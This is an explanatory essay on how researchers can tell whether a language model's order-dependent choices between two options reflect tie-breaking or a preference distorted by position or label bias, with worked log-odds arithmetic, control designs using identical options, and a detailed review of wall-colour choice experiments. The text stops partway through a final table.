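# Telling preference distortions from tie-breaking in language-model choices, with equal options as controls

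## Why the same choice can come from a tie or from a distorted preference

Large language models often have to choose between two options. Employers ask them which of two applicants has the stronger resume, developers ask which of two answers is better, and researchers ask which of two outcomes they would prefer, to find out what (if anything) they value. The choice often depends on which option comes first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, tested 18 models that judge other models' answers. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs that it saw in both orders. Most judges are far more consistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the average judge picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons of overall quality, and whichever came second in 5.4%.

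Suppose a model chooses between options a and b, and picks whichever comes first. It may have no preference and, because it has to name one, pick the first out of habit. Or it may prefer b, but so weakly that listing a first is enough to make it pick a. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, call the first case tie-breaking and compare it to always guessing option C on a multiple-choice test. They call the second a distortion, and note that earlier work on order effects, in both people and machines, rarely distinguished the two.

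### Forced choices, positions and labels

The problem arises because the question is a forced choice, so the model must name one of the options and cannot say that they are equal. For example, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two states of the world as option A and option B, asks which one the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only the letter. This format can hide a good deal of neutrality. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of their answers, depending on the model.

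"Depends" and "equal" describe slightly different states. A model is indifferent when neither option attracts it more than the other, but a chooser can also be undecided because different considerations favor different options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) treats these as separate states and simulates how people might respond when forced to choose in either state, such as by letting their most important priority decide. In all these cases, a forced choice gives the researcher only one letter.

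A model that isn't allowed to report a tie can still break ties in a consistent way. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether an item was among an agent's top few choices when the cut-off fell inside a group of tied items, so neither "yes" nor "no" was correct. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time when it could. Without that option, almost all of its uncertain answers became "yes" rather than splitting evenly between "yes" and "no". This is a tie-breaking rule, a fixed habit that decides the choice when the model has no preference. In this case the model favored a word, but when the options are in a list, it can favor a position or a label.

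An order effect is a change in which option the model picks when the same options appear in a different order. A label effect is a lean towards an option because of its tag, such as "A" or "Candidate A", whatever its content or position. The two are easy to confuse because A usually comes first. If researchers swap the two texts but leave the letters in place, a model that favours the letter A and one that favours the first position give identical answers. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues that traced the lean to the letters rather than the positions, so some of what other studies report as an order effect is probably a label effect. From here on, "order effect" includes any label effect that occurs when each label stays in the same position.

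### A model with a content gap and an order effect

A little arithmetic shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. The model below goes back to work on paired comparisons that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it to language models that judge answers. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking option a. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 mean 88%, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%. The content gap is how strongly the content of the options favours a over b, in log-odds. Then:

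log-odds of a when a comes first = (content gap + order effect) / temperature

log-odds of a when a comes second = (content gap − order effect) / temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The model divides the scores of the possible answers by the temperature before it draws one, so a low temperature magnifies the differences between those scores. At temperature 0, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, although Yin and colleagues still saw occasional variation.

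A tie is a content gap of zero. A distortion is a gap that is not zero but smaller than the order effect, which means that moving the options around can reverse the choice. If the gap is larger than the order effect, the model's likeliest answer is the same option in both orders. (Yin and colleagues call the three cases indifferent, fragile and robust.) With an order effect of 2 towards the first option, the figures are these:

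| Content gap | Picks a when a is first, temperature 1 | Picks a when a is second, temperature 1 | Order-averaged share of a, temperature 1 | Behaviour near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 88% | 12% | 50% | always the first option |
| 0.5 (distortion) | 92% | 18% | 55% | always the first option |
| 3 (preference survives) | 99% | 73% | 86% | always a |

The order-averaged share is how often the model picks an option when researchers show both orders equally often. At temperature 1, this share differs by only five points between the tie and the distortion, which is easy to miss in a small sample. The difference also appears in the first-choice rate, which is how often the model picks whichever option came first, calculated separately for each order. Under the tie, this rate is 88% in both orders. Under the distortion, it is 92% when a comes first and 82% when b comes first.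 Pooling the two orders loses this information, because the pooled rates are 88% for the tie and 87% for the distortion.

Lowering the temperature removes even the five-point difference. Under the distortion, the order-averaged share of a is 52% at temperature 0.5 and 50.1% at 0.25. Near 0, the model takes the first option every time, just as it does under the tie, so repeating the question at temperature 0 does not help tell the distortion from the tie.

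Yin and colleagues illustrate the point with utilities instead of log-odds. Their imaginary model values a at 5 and b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever option comes first. Without noise, the first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 if it is a and by 5.3 to 5 if it is b. If random noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first and b wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Option b then takes 62.5% of all choices, which reveals the preference that the bonus for coming first had hidden.

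Many experiments nonetheless run without randomness. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports tests of 4,200 pairs, each shown in both orders, under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word and is equivalent to temperature 0. A pair is candidate-consistent if both verdicts select the same response, and position-locked if both select the same letter. The grading criteria conflicted on 1,345 pairs, and in the five models with any candidate-consistent pairs among them, between 4.61% and 13.09% were candidate-consistent. All 577 of these consistent choices went to the response that won on more criteria, so content clearly affected them. Content may also have influenced the position-locked pairs too weakly to change a verdict, but greedy decoding can't show whether it did.

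Researchers can separate the content gap from the order effect if they have verdicts from both orders and the choices include some randomness. In the distortion example, the log-odds of a are 2.5 when a comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. Half their sum is the content gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the order effect, 2. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) do much the same with graded verdicts in *The Format is the Filter*, reasoning that a preference for an answer moves with the answer when the order is swapped, but a preference for a position does not. A single pair shown in only one order is not enough, because a model that picks a 92% of the time when a comes first could have a content gap of 2.5 and no order effect, or no content gap and an order effect of 2.5.

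An order effect of 2 is large but plausible. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports fitted position terms of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 on a set of text summaries, where negative values mean a bias towards the second position. If those terms are in log-odds, as in the model here, Claude-Haiku-4.5's order effect is similar in size to the one in the worked example, but the pattern would be "always the second" instead of "always the first".

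The model's weak point is its assumption that the order effect doesn't depend on the content of the options. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) presents evidence against this. Judges who received two identical plain answers declared a tie every time, in both orders, but order affected the same judges' choices once one of the answers included something that looked like a citation. Yin and colleagues also found that the direction of the order effect changed with the quality of the options. The arithmetic is therefore best read as describing one pair of options at a time.

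### What a distortion costs

A tie-break costs the person who relies on the answer nothing, at least by the model's own ranking, since either option would have done. Yin and colleagues call it "relatively harmless", and the qualifier is fair: of two equally good applicants, the one whose resume always comes second has a grievance, even if the employer loses nothing. A distortion is a loss for the employer as well. In the worked example the model picks the option it ranks lower half of the time near temperature 0, namely whenever that option comes first. Without the order effect it would never do so. At temperature 1 it picks the lower-ranked option 45% of the time, against 38% without the order effect. (Its ranking may of course be mistaken, but that is a separate problem.)

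The two explanations also call for different treatment of the data. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a judge's verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise picks the winner at random. In their final evaluation, Gondara and colleagues give each side half a point when the two orders don't produce a clear win. These rules are sensible for a tie, but when the choice comes from a distorted preference, they delete a preference that exists.

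At temperature 1, averaging over the orders shrinks the preference but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues show that, for options close in quality, averaging multiplies the content gap by roughly 1 − D², where D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good options minus the chance of picking the second. For an order effect of 2, D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. In the worked example, the content gap is 0.5, but averaging gives option a a share of 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.21. If one instead removes the order effect from the equation, as Cai and colleagues do, the share of option a is 62%.

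The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order effects are strongest when the options are close in quality. Both tie-breaking and a distorted preference predict this pattern, because a distortion also needs a small gap to change the choice. Order effects that persist when the gap is large are more informative. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tried to infer from choices how much a model would pay for various features, Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option. It would be odd if every pair in such an experiment were a tie. More likely, position outweighed any preference the model may have had based on the features.

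### Making the options equal

In an equal-options control, the content gap is zero, so any lean comes from position or label, and its size is the order effect. Researchers can then look for an effect beyond this lean in pairs whose options differ. The control can also test a belief that two options are equal. If the order-averaged share departs from 50% at temperature 1, the belief is wrong, and the model's consistent choice of the first option at temperature 0 was a distortion.

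Using identical text for both options is the strictest way to make them equal. Nothing in the content can favour either side, so a distortion is impossible, and *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) calls any preference that appears "pure prior". However, a model may notice that the options match. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models had to pick between two candidates with the same traits listed in a different order, and Claude refused every time, saying the candidates were the same.

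Options that differ in wording avoid this, but researchers then have to establish that the options are equal. Yin and colleagues used the model's own choices to do this, keeping pairs of wall colours where the model consistently preferred neither. At temperature 0, every pair whose preference gap is smaller than the order effect passes this filter, so the pairs that pass are only candidates for ties. For resumes, they also tested each resume under each of two names and in both orders, so that a preference for a name would not be mistaken for a preference for a resume. This cancels the effect of the names but not the effect of differences between the resumes themselves.

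Equal options can also be identified less directly, by fitting a utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues use many forced choices to estimate each outcome's average utility and the spread around it, and two outcomes with nearly the same average are equal up to the error of the fit. Studies of judges more often use equivalent answers, which can be the same text twice or two solutions that are both correct or both wrong. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* lets its judges answer "no preference" because two solutions may both be right or both be wrong. A researcher can also stipulate the tie. Some prompts in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describe a user who is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. Because the indifference is the user's, a model that leans one way on that user's behalf has departed from its instructions, whatever its own preferences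 may be.

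## Identical options

In the best-known test of choice between identical options, experimenters posing as market researchers asked passers-by to compare four pairs of nylon stockings. They said the pairs were different, but all four were identical. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the study and argues that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their answers, and can be unaware that something has influenced them.

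Since the stockings were identical, the preference for the right-hand pair must have come from its position. That pair may have benefited from being on the right or from being the last that shoppers looked at, and the result doesn't show which. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people favoured the middle of a selection instead, including choices of highlighter pens and chairs. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste between two and five wines one at a time and then pick the best. The first wine had a large advantage.

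The shoppers thought they were comparing different goods, but a language model with two identical texts in its prompt can detect that they match and may refuse to choose, as Claude did with the two matching candidates. One way to avoid this is to test a model that cannot object.

### Up to twelve copies of one description

Khan and L tested Laya, a small model (421 million parameters) that answers multiple-choice questions without writing anything. A chat model's choice is whichever letter or name it writes. Laya reads the question and all the options once, with a marker in front of each option. It computes a score at each marker and turns the scores into probabilities. It therefore can't have a habit of writing "A", although the letters in its input may still affect the scores. Researchers can also see which options it favors directly from the probabilities, without asking the same question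 hundreds of times.

Khan and L gave the model 3, 5 or 12 options with the same description and assigned letters to slots at random. Because each letter appears in each slot about equally often, averaging the probabilities by slot shows the lean towards each slot, and averaging them by letter shows the lean towards each letter. With 12 options, Laya's most probable slot received 18% and its least probable 4%, compared with 8.3% for every slot under equal treatment.

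The table shows how much of the probability would have to move to make all the slots, or all the letters, equally likely. It also covers three versions that Khan and L trained on 2,818 more questions. They put the options in a new random order each time for Maya-v1 but not for the second version. For the third, they also shuffled the options but used a "parallel layout", in which every option has the same position number and no option can affect how the model processes another.

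| Version | 3 options: slot / letter | 5 options: slot / letter | 12 options: slot / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 6.0% / 6.4% | 5.8% / 3.0% | 21.6% / 12.5% |
| Trained without shuffling | 4.6% / 2.6% | 7.4% / 4.8% | 4.2% / 4.3% |
| Maya-v1 (shuffled) | 6.4% / 6.0% | 6.7% / 4.8% | 11.0% / 6.7% |
| Parallel layout | 0.2% / 3.7% | 1.6% / 3.1% | 2.0% / 6.2% |

The parallel layout nearly removes the lean towards a slot but leaves a lean towards certain letters, so the two have at least partly different causes. Khan and L give no margins of error for these figures. By design, the parallel layout should produce almost no lean towards a slot, so the 0.2% to 2.0% lean measured there is a rough guide to how much chance alone can produce.

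The jump at 12 options is probably smaller than it looks. Laya divides its scores by a temperature of 1.76 when there are three to five options, but by 0.5 when there are more than ten, which magnifies differences between slots. If the reported probabilities include this step, as the model's ordinary output does, the gap between the top and bottom slots before scaling is about 0.5 for 3 options, 0.6 for 5 and 0.8 for 12. The lean still grows with the number of options, but much more slowly.

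These averages may also hide stronger leans in single prompts, because leans towards different slots would cancel out. According to a comment in Laya's code, the raw scores of five identical options had a spread of 3.59, about six times the average gap.

### Exchanging positions and labels

Assigning letters at random balances them only over many trials. With two options, four arrangements balance them exactly. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, used this design on Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models that, like Laya, return choices and probabilities instead of text. Take two texts, u and v, and record the probability that the model picks u:

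| Arrangement | Label of u | Position of u | Probability of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | first | p₀ |
| Labels exchanged | B | first | p_L |
| Positions exchanged | A | second | p_P |
| Both exchanged | B | second | p_LP |

The two leans are then:

lean towards the first position = (p₀ + p_L − p_P − p_LP) / 2

lean towards label B = (p_L + p_LP − p₀ − p_P) / 2

In the first formula, u comes first in the two terms with a plus sign and second in the two with a minus sign. Each pair has u once as A and once as B, so a preference for either letter cancels. The second formula reverses the roles of position and letter, so a preference for either position cancels. Any preference for u itself appears in all four terms and cancels in both formulas.

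Most studies swap the texts but not the letters, so they compare only the first and last rows of the table. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives p₀ − p_LP, so an ordinary swap measures the lean towards the first position minus the lean towards B. This difference can be misleading, as Agrawal and Mamidi's results show. When Clef Flash chose the funnier of two texts, it had no lean towards either position but favoured the letter A by 8.6 percentage points. An ordinary swap would have shown an order effect of 8.6 points, all of it due to the label. When Jev chose the more helpful of two responses, it favoured the second position by 2.3 points and the letter A by 1.6. Because A usually comes first, these leans partly cancel, and an ordinary swap would have shown an order effect of only 0.7 points.

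The formulas average over any difference in a label's effect between positions. Agrawal and Mamidi checked for such a difference by subtracting p_LP − p_P from p_L − p₀. It never exceeded 0.30 points, and no case remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But the leans changed with the task. Clef Flash favoured A when judging humour and B, by 8.2 points, when judging summaries, so a label effect measured on one task may not hold for another.

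This study used pairs of different texts, with 1,500 pairs for each task. If u and v are identical, the four arrangements reduce to two, because only the order of A and B can change. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when A comes first, and picks B 70% of the time when B comes first. On average, it picks the first option 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the lean towards the first position is 50 points. It picks A 80% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, which averages 55%, against 45% for B, so the lean towards A is 10 points. Hiring prompts that use labels such as "Candidate A" need the same swap in label order.

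### Labels that carry no order

Another approach is to use labels that don't suggest an order. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads text and images, pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts. Each set appeared in three rotated orders. With the labels A to D, the model picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if it had chosen evenly. With two-character codes unrelated to the order, it picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, so the letter A was not the cause.

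The images were not identical, so this test controls for content by rotating them through the slots. Three rotations don't put every image in a set of four in every slot, but Seo also ran those sets in a fourth rotation, which completes the cycle. The first slot still received 52.5% of the choices, against an even share of 25%. Seo added both checks after seeing the main results, and they cover one model. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the even share. But its choice changed with the order on 43.0% of prompts, so the lack of an average lean toward the first slot does not show that order has no effect.

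Changing the labels also made little difference to how often a chat model picked the first option. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four answers to questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first answer, picking it 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The labels mattered more for the last answer, which it picked 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, in the same order. These results differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, who traced the lean mainly to the letters. Clef Flash fits Zheng's account but Qwen3-VL-4B does not, so researchers have to check each model separately.

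### A liking for a particular word

When the labels are codes or names, a model may also favour one because of the word itself. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated this preference from the effect of order in Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained an older official guideline and a newer team update that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of running a project. Fitch measured e, the log-probability of "Waterfall" minus that of "Agile". If these are the only two answers, e is the log-odds of "Waterfall".

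Each pair of words needs four prompts. In the first (e₁), the guideline comes first and recommends "Agile", and the update recommends "Waterfall". The second (e₂) reverses the order of the documents. The third and fourth (e₃ and e₄) repeat these two with the words exchanged. Then:

liking for "Waterfall" = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

pull of the newer document = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

lean towards the second document = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

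For example, suppose the four values are 1.7, 2.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The liking for "Waterfall" is 1, the pull of the newer document is also 1, and the lean towards the second document is −0.3, so the model slightly favours the first. A researcher who only reversed the documents would have just 1.7 and 2.3. Their average, 2, is the sum of the liking for the word and the pull of the newer document, and the researcher could not separate the two.

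In the condition Fitch relies on most, the average word preference across 13 pairs was 0.003, and the lean towards the first document was 0.265. The first figure averages positive and negative values, so strong preferences in different pairs can offset each other, though Fitch takes it as proof that the model's word preferences had cancelled out. Fitch also chose the pairs by hand to be evenly matched, and the limit on word preferences still allowed a preference of up to 2 within a pair, which corresponds to choosing one word 88% of the time. None of this affects the estimate of the order effect, because word preferences of any size cancel out of its formula.

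Because Fitch read the probabilities directly, the method also detects leans that are too weak to change the model's answer at temperature 0.

### Whether the habit survives a real difference

Fitch's results suggest that the order effect varies between pairs, so measuring it on identical options may not show how strong a preference must be to outweigh it in other pairs. With neutral headings and no repeated key phrase, the lean towards the first document was 0.884 when the two documents matched word for word apart from the recommended word, and 0.635 when their wording differed. Part of the difference may arise because Fitch averaged the second figure over two assignments of the wording and the first over only one. But if near-copies do strengthen the order effect, a test with identical options will overstate it for options whose wording differs.

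Khan and L's results suggest that the identical-options test can rank two models in the wrong order. With 12 identical options, Maya-v1 gave its top slot 2.2 times the probability of its bottom slot, compared with 1.4 times for the version trained without shuffling. But on 951 real questions, reordering the options changed Maya-v1's answer only 7.2% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other version. This contrast is only suggestive, because the rates overlapped when Khan and L repeated the training with different random seeds, ranging from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without. The training also refits the temperature, which affects the probability ratios but not how often reordering changes the answer.

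Ovcharov tested more directly whether content affects a model's choices despite a position habit, by putting the correct exam answer in each of the four slots in turn, still without showing the question. A model that chooses by position alone picks each slot at a fixed rate, so its four accuracies must add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last, which reflects a very strong position habit. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also responding to what the answers said. Given four identical answers, it could have looked just like a model that ignored their content.

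## Wall colours that the model itself treats as equal

Identical options show what a model does when it has nothing to prefer. Testing whether its position habit can override a preference requires options that differ but leave the model without a strong preference. Yin and colleagues looked for such options among wall colours. Their prompt asks "Which color is the best for a kids room", names two colours joined by "or", and tells the model to answer with exactly one of them. The colours have no letter or number labels, so a preference for the label A cannot affect the result, but a preference for a colour's name still can, because the model answers by writing that name.

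### Choosing the pairs

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They had each model list colours it rated as comparable, and sorted the colours into four tiers by how well they suit a child's room: Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal tier contains Aqua Mist, Soft Sky Blue and Pale Turquoise, and its Harsh tier contains Onyx, Obsidian and Smoky Black.

In a check of the tiers, the models chose between colours from adjacent tiers and picked the higher-tier colours more often in every comparison (p ≤ 0.001). This confirms the order of the tiers but not the size of the gaps between them, since with enough trials, picking the higher tier just 55% of the time can produce a p-value that small.

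From each tier, they first kept three colours that each won in at least one of their six possible orders. They then tested the three possible pairs and picked one in which neither colour won consistently. This gave each model its own four pairs, twelve in all. They showed each pair to its model 50 times in each order at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

### From the first colour to the second

At temperature 0, each model chose a single position in at least 98% of the trials within each tier, but that position varied by tier. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour in the Ideal and Fair tiers and the second in the other two. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first only in the Ideal tier, and Llama 3 8B chose the first in every tier except Harsh.

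The table gives the share of trials at temperature 1 in which the model picked the first colour, with both orders pooled. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model.

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 98% | 73% | 72% | 91% |
| Fair | 89% | 15% | 86% | 16% |
| Plain | 31% | 20% | 60% | 4% |
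| Harsh | 21% | 15% | 16% | 2% |

All four models favour the first colour at the top of the scale and the second at the bottom. The first colour's share does not always decline smoothly. Llama's rises before it falls, and its 60% in the Plain tier is within the range of chance for 100 trials (p = 0.057). Each cell also uses only one pair, so the effect of quality can't be separated from the effect of the particular colours. Every Ideal pair, for example, is two blues. However, the same paper's resumes show a similar shift, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to blue paint.

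The shift rules out the simplest tie-breaking rule, "always take the first", and shows that the models respond to how good the colours are even when position decides between them. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a reference point from its training data, and that this inflates options above the reference point and penalises options below it. They concede that it is unclear how this would explain their results with three colours. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always took the middle colour in the Plain tier, while Llama 3 8B split all its choices in the Fair tier between the first and the last. A cruder rule, accepting the first colour if it is good enough and otherwise moving on, also fits the results for pairs, but it doesn't explain why a model would stop at the second of three equally drab colours.

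### Whether newer models do the same

GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. A limited search found no repeat of the colour experiment on newer models, so the evidence on whether its results hold for them is indirect.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that models which reason at length before answering are almost immune. This finding concerns how well models perform when the order of information changes, so it does not show that the colour results are limited to small models that answer quickly. Reasoning can find the right answer when a question has one, but neither of two equally good colours is the right answer.

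*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, in which models chose between two first names, two numbers or two fictional cities. Each model made 20,000 choices for each kind of item, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first option 82% of the time for names, 63% for numbers and 51% for cities. GPT-5 Mini, which by default reasons before it answers, was close to even for names and numbers but picked the first city only 39% of the time. Order effects therefore persist in newer models when there is no right answer, including in one that reasons.

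The direction of the effect also varies within a model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used one model to repeat several political science studies, found a lean of 3.6 percentage points towards the second statement in one study and almost none in another. Neither paper varied the quality of the options, so neither tests the quality-dependent shift that Yin and colleagues reported. But both count against Yin and colleagues' suggestion to treat a strong lean towards the first option as a sign that both options are good. A user would have to work out what a lean means for each model and question.

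The size of the effect generalises even less well. Fitch found that Gemma 4 favoured the first document in all ten conditions tested, but that the strength of the lean varied about fivefold with superficial changes of wording. Yin and colleagues used only one wording for pairs of colours. Results can also differ between runs of the same prompt. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalyses choices between texts by people and by models, describes two runs of one comparison on the same day. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. The percentages in the table are best read as results for one prompt and one batch of queries.

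### The three classes and the role of noise

Yin and colleagues classify a pair by how the model chooses at two temperatures. If it picks colour a over colour b in both orders at temperature 0, its preference for a is robust, and the order-averaged share of a is close to 100%. If its answer changes with the order, this share is close to 50%, and the model may have a fragile preference for a, a fragile preference for b, or no preference. Repeated trials at temperature 1 are meant to distinguish these cases. A share that differs significantly from 50% indicates a fragile preference for the colour with the larger share. Otherwise the model counts as indifferent between the two colours.

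"Robust" here means only that the preference stays the same when the options are reordered. GPT-4o-mini had a robust preference for Pale Coral over Emerald Green, but when Yin and colleagues added Beige and listed the options as Emerald Green, Pale Coral, Beige, it consistently chose Emerald Green.

The case for using temperature 1 rests on the imaginary model from the first section, which values a at 5 and b at 5.1 and adds a bonus of 0.2, plus random noise, to whichever comes first. When a comes first, it leads by 0.1, so b wins only if the noise is below −0.1. (Yin and colleagues use utilities only for illustration, and do not claim that the models have a utility function or satisfy the axioms of rational choice.)

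How clearly the preference shows depends on the amount of noise:

| Range of the noise | b wins when a is first | b wins when b is first | Order-averaged share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| −1 to 1 | 45% | 65% | 55% |

With too little noise, the model always picks the first option and the preference stays hidden, while too much noise makes the choice close to a coin toss. Temperature 1 may not fall in the useful range between these for a given model and pair.

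Sampling at temperature 1 may supply too little noise for some newer models. When Blumer and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1, it picked the name listed first 82% of the time at all three. One explanation is that, for most of these prompts, the model already puts nearly all the probability on one answer at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature changes little. If so, a weak preference could stay hidden at temperature 1 just as it does at 0. But the 82% is an average over many pairs and wordings, so changes in individual pairs may have cancelled out.

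### Six hundred trials per pair

Yin and colleagues looked for suppressed preferences in the three older models by running another 250 trials per order at temperature 1, which brought the total to 600 per pair. The table shows the more popular colour in each pair, the colour it beat and its share. Asterisks mark the leans that they count as significant at the 5% level.

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
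|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Aqua Mist over Soft Sky Blue, 53% | Sky Blue over Robin's Egg Blue, 54%* | Light Blue over Robin's Egg Blue, 53% |
| Fair | Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow, 56%* | Pistachio over Pale Periwinkle, 51% | Creamy Yellow over Light Yellow, 54%* |
| Plain | Eggshell White over Antique White, 55%* | Pale Linen over Oyster, 64%* | Beige over Off-White, 52% |
| Harsh | Onyx over Obsidian, 56%* | Black over Hot Pink, 61%* | Hot Pink over Burgundy, 65%* |

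Yin and colleagues count eight of the twelve leans as significant, with shares between 54% and 65%. The two at 54% are borderline for 600 trials, but the three largest have p-values below one in a million. In at least those three pairs, the model favours one colour, although only position seemed to matter at temperature 0. The researchers conclude that order can make a model choose an option it ranks lower.

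The evidence that the other four pairs are ties is weaker, because a strong order effect can hide a preference even at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini picked the first Ideal colour 98% of the time, an order effect of about 3.9 in log-odds. With an effect that large, the log-odds model from the first section predicts that a content gap of 0.5 would give the preferred colour a share of only 51%, too close to 50% for 600 trials to detect. Llama's order effect in the Plain tier was only about 0.4, so the same gap would give a share of 62%. Llama's 52% for Beige is therefore reasonable evidence that any preference is small, but GPT-4o-mini's 53% for Aqua Mist is consistent with a substantial one.

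By the same arithmetic, these shares reliably show which of two preferences is stronger only if the order effect is the same in both pairs. Yin and colleagues suggest that if a model chooses one option 60% of the time and, in a different pair, another option 80% of the time, the second preference is stronger. But the 60% may reflect the stronger preference if a larger order effect partly hides it.

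### What the selection builds in

At temperature 0, if neither colour in a pair wins consistently, the order of the options must decide the choice. The pairs were selected for having no consistent winner, which partly explains why order decided all twelve. This result therefore doesn't show how often order decides between comparable colours in general. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many candidate pairs failed the test. The earlier choice of three colours for each tier had also favoured sets whose winner changed with the order.

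The filter did not create the shift between tiers, because a pair could pass whether the model always chose the first colour or always the second. It did not create the leans at temperature 1 either. If anything, it limited them by removing pairs in which the model preferred one colour strongly enough to choose it in both orders.

The selection complicates comparisons between models, since each model has its own colours. Yin and colleagues observe that Claude 3 Haiku switches to the second position at a higher tier than the other two models. But its Fair pair is Pale Periwinkle and Pistachio, while Llama's is Light Yellow and Creamy Yellow. The difference may arise because Claude switches earlier, or because its Fair colours are worse than the other models'.

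The abstract states that order effects can lead models to select "strictly inferior options", but in this experiment an inferior colour is only one that the same model chooses less often at temperature 1. No outside standard makes Buttercream Yellow worse than Gentle Coral for a child's room. Claude 3 Haiku chose Black over Hot Pink in 61% of trials, and many parents would disagree with that choice. An order effect that led the model to pick Hot Pink would distort its preference, but those parents would consider the result better.

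Pairs from different tiers would provide a stronger test. If order could make a model choose a Plain colour over a Fair one, the mistake would contradict a ranking the researchers had checked separately. The ranking would still be the model's own, but it would not come from the trials used to detect the distortion.

### A preference for the colour or a habit with its name

A steady lean towards one colour could itself be a tie-breaking rule. Onyx and Obsidian both name a near-black colour, and neither is obviously the better paint. GPT-4o-mini may choose Onyx 56% of the time because it generates that word more readily. In that case, the model tends to favour certain positions and certain words, but has no preference between the colours that either tendency could distort.

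Blumer and colleagues show that models can consistently favour words with certain forms. When only one of two first names began with a vowel, four of their five models chose that name about 75% of the time. The models also favoured names with more "bouba" letters, which stand for the soft sounds that people tend to associate with round shapes, although this tendency was weaker and not significant in every model. Sound is a good reason to choose a baby's name but not a paint, because the wall will look the same whatever the paint is called.

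Also asking for the worse colour would help to separate a preference for a colour from a tendency to write its name. If GPT-4o-mini prefers Onyx to Obsidian for a child's room, it should name Onyx more often than Obsidian when asked for the better colour and less often when asked for the worse one. If it merely tends to write "Onyx", it should name Onyx more often in both cases.

The reversed question can also reveal what kind of order effect is at work. Being first might raise a colour's value, as the bonus of 0.2 does in the utility example. The model would then be less likely to name that colour as the worst. Or the model might have a habit of answering with the first colour it reads, in which case it would favour the first colour under both questions. Both orders of both questions make four prompts. For each, take the log-odds of answering with colour a:

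| Question | Position of a | Log-odds of answering a |
|---|---|---|
| Best | first | b₁ |
| Best | second | b₂ |
| Worst | first | w₁ |
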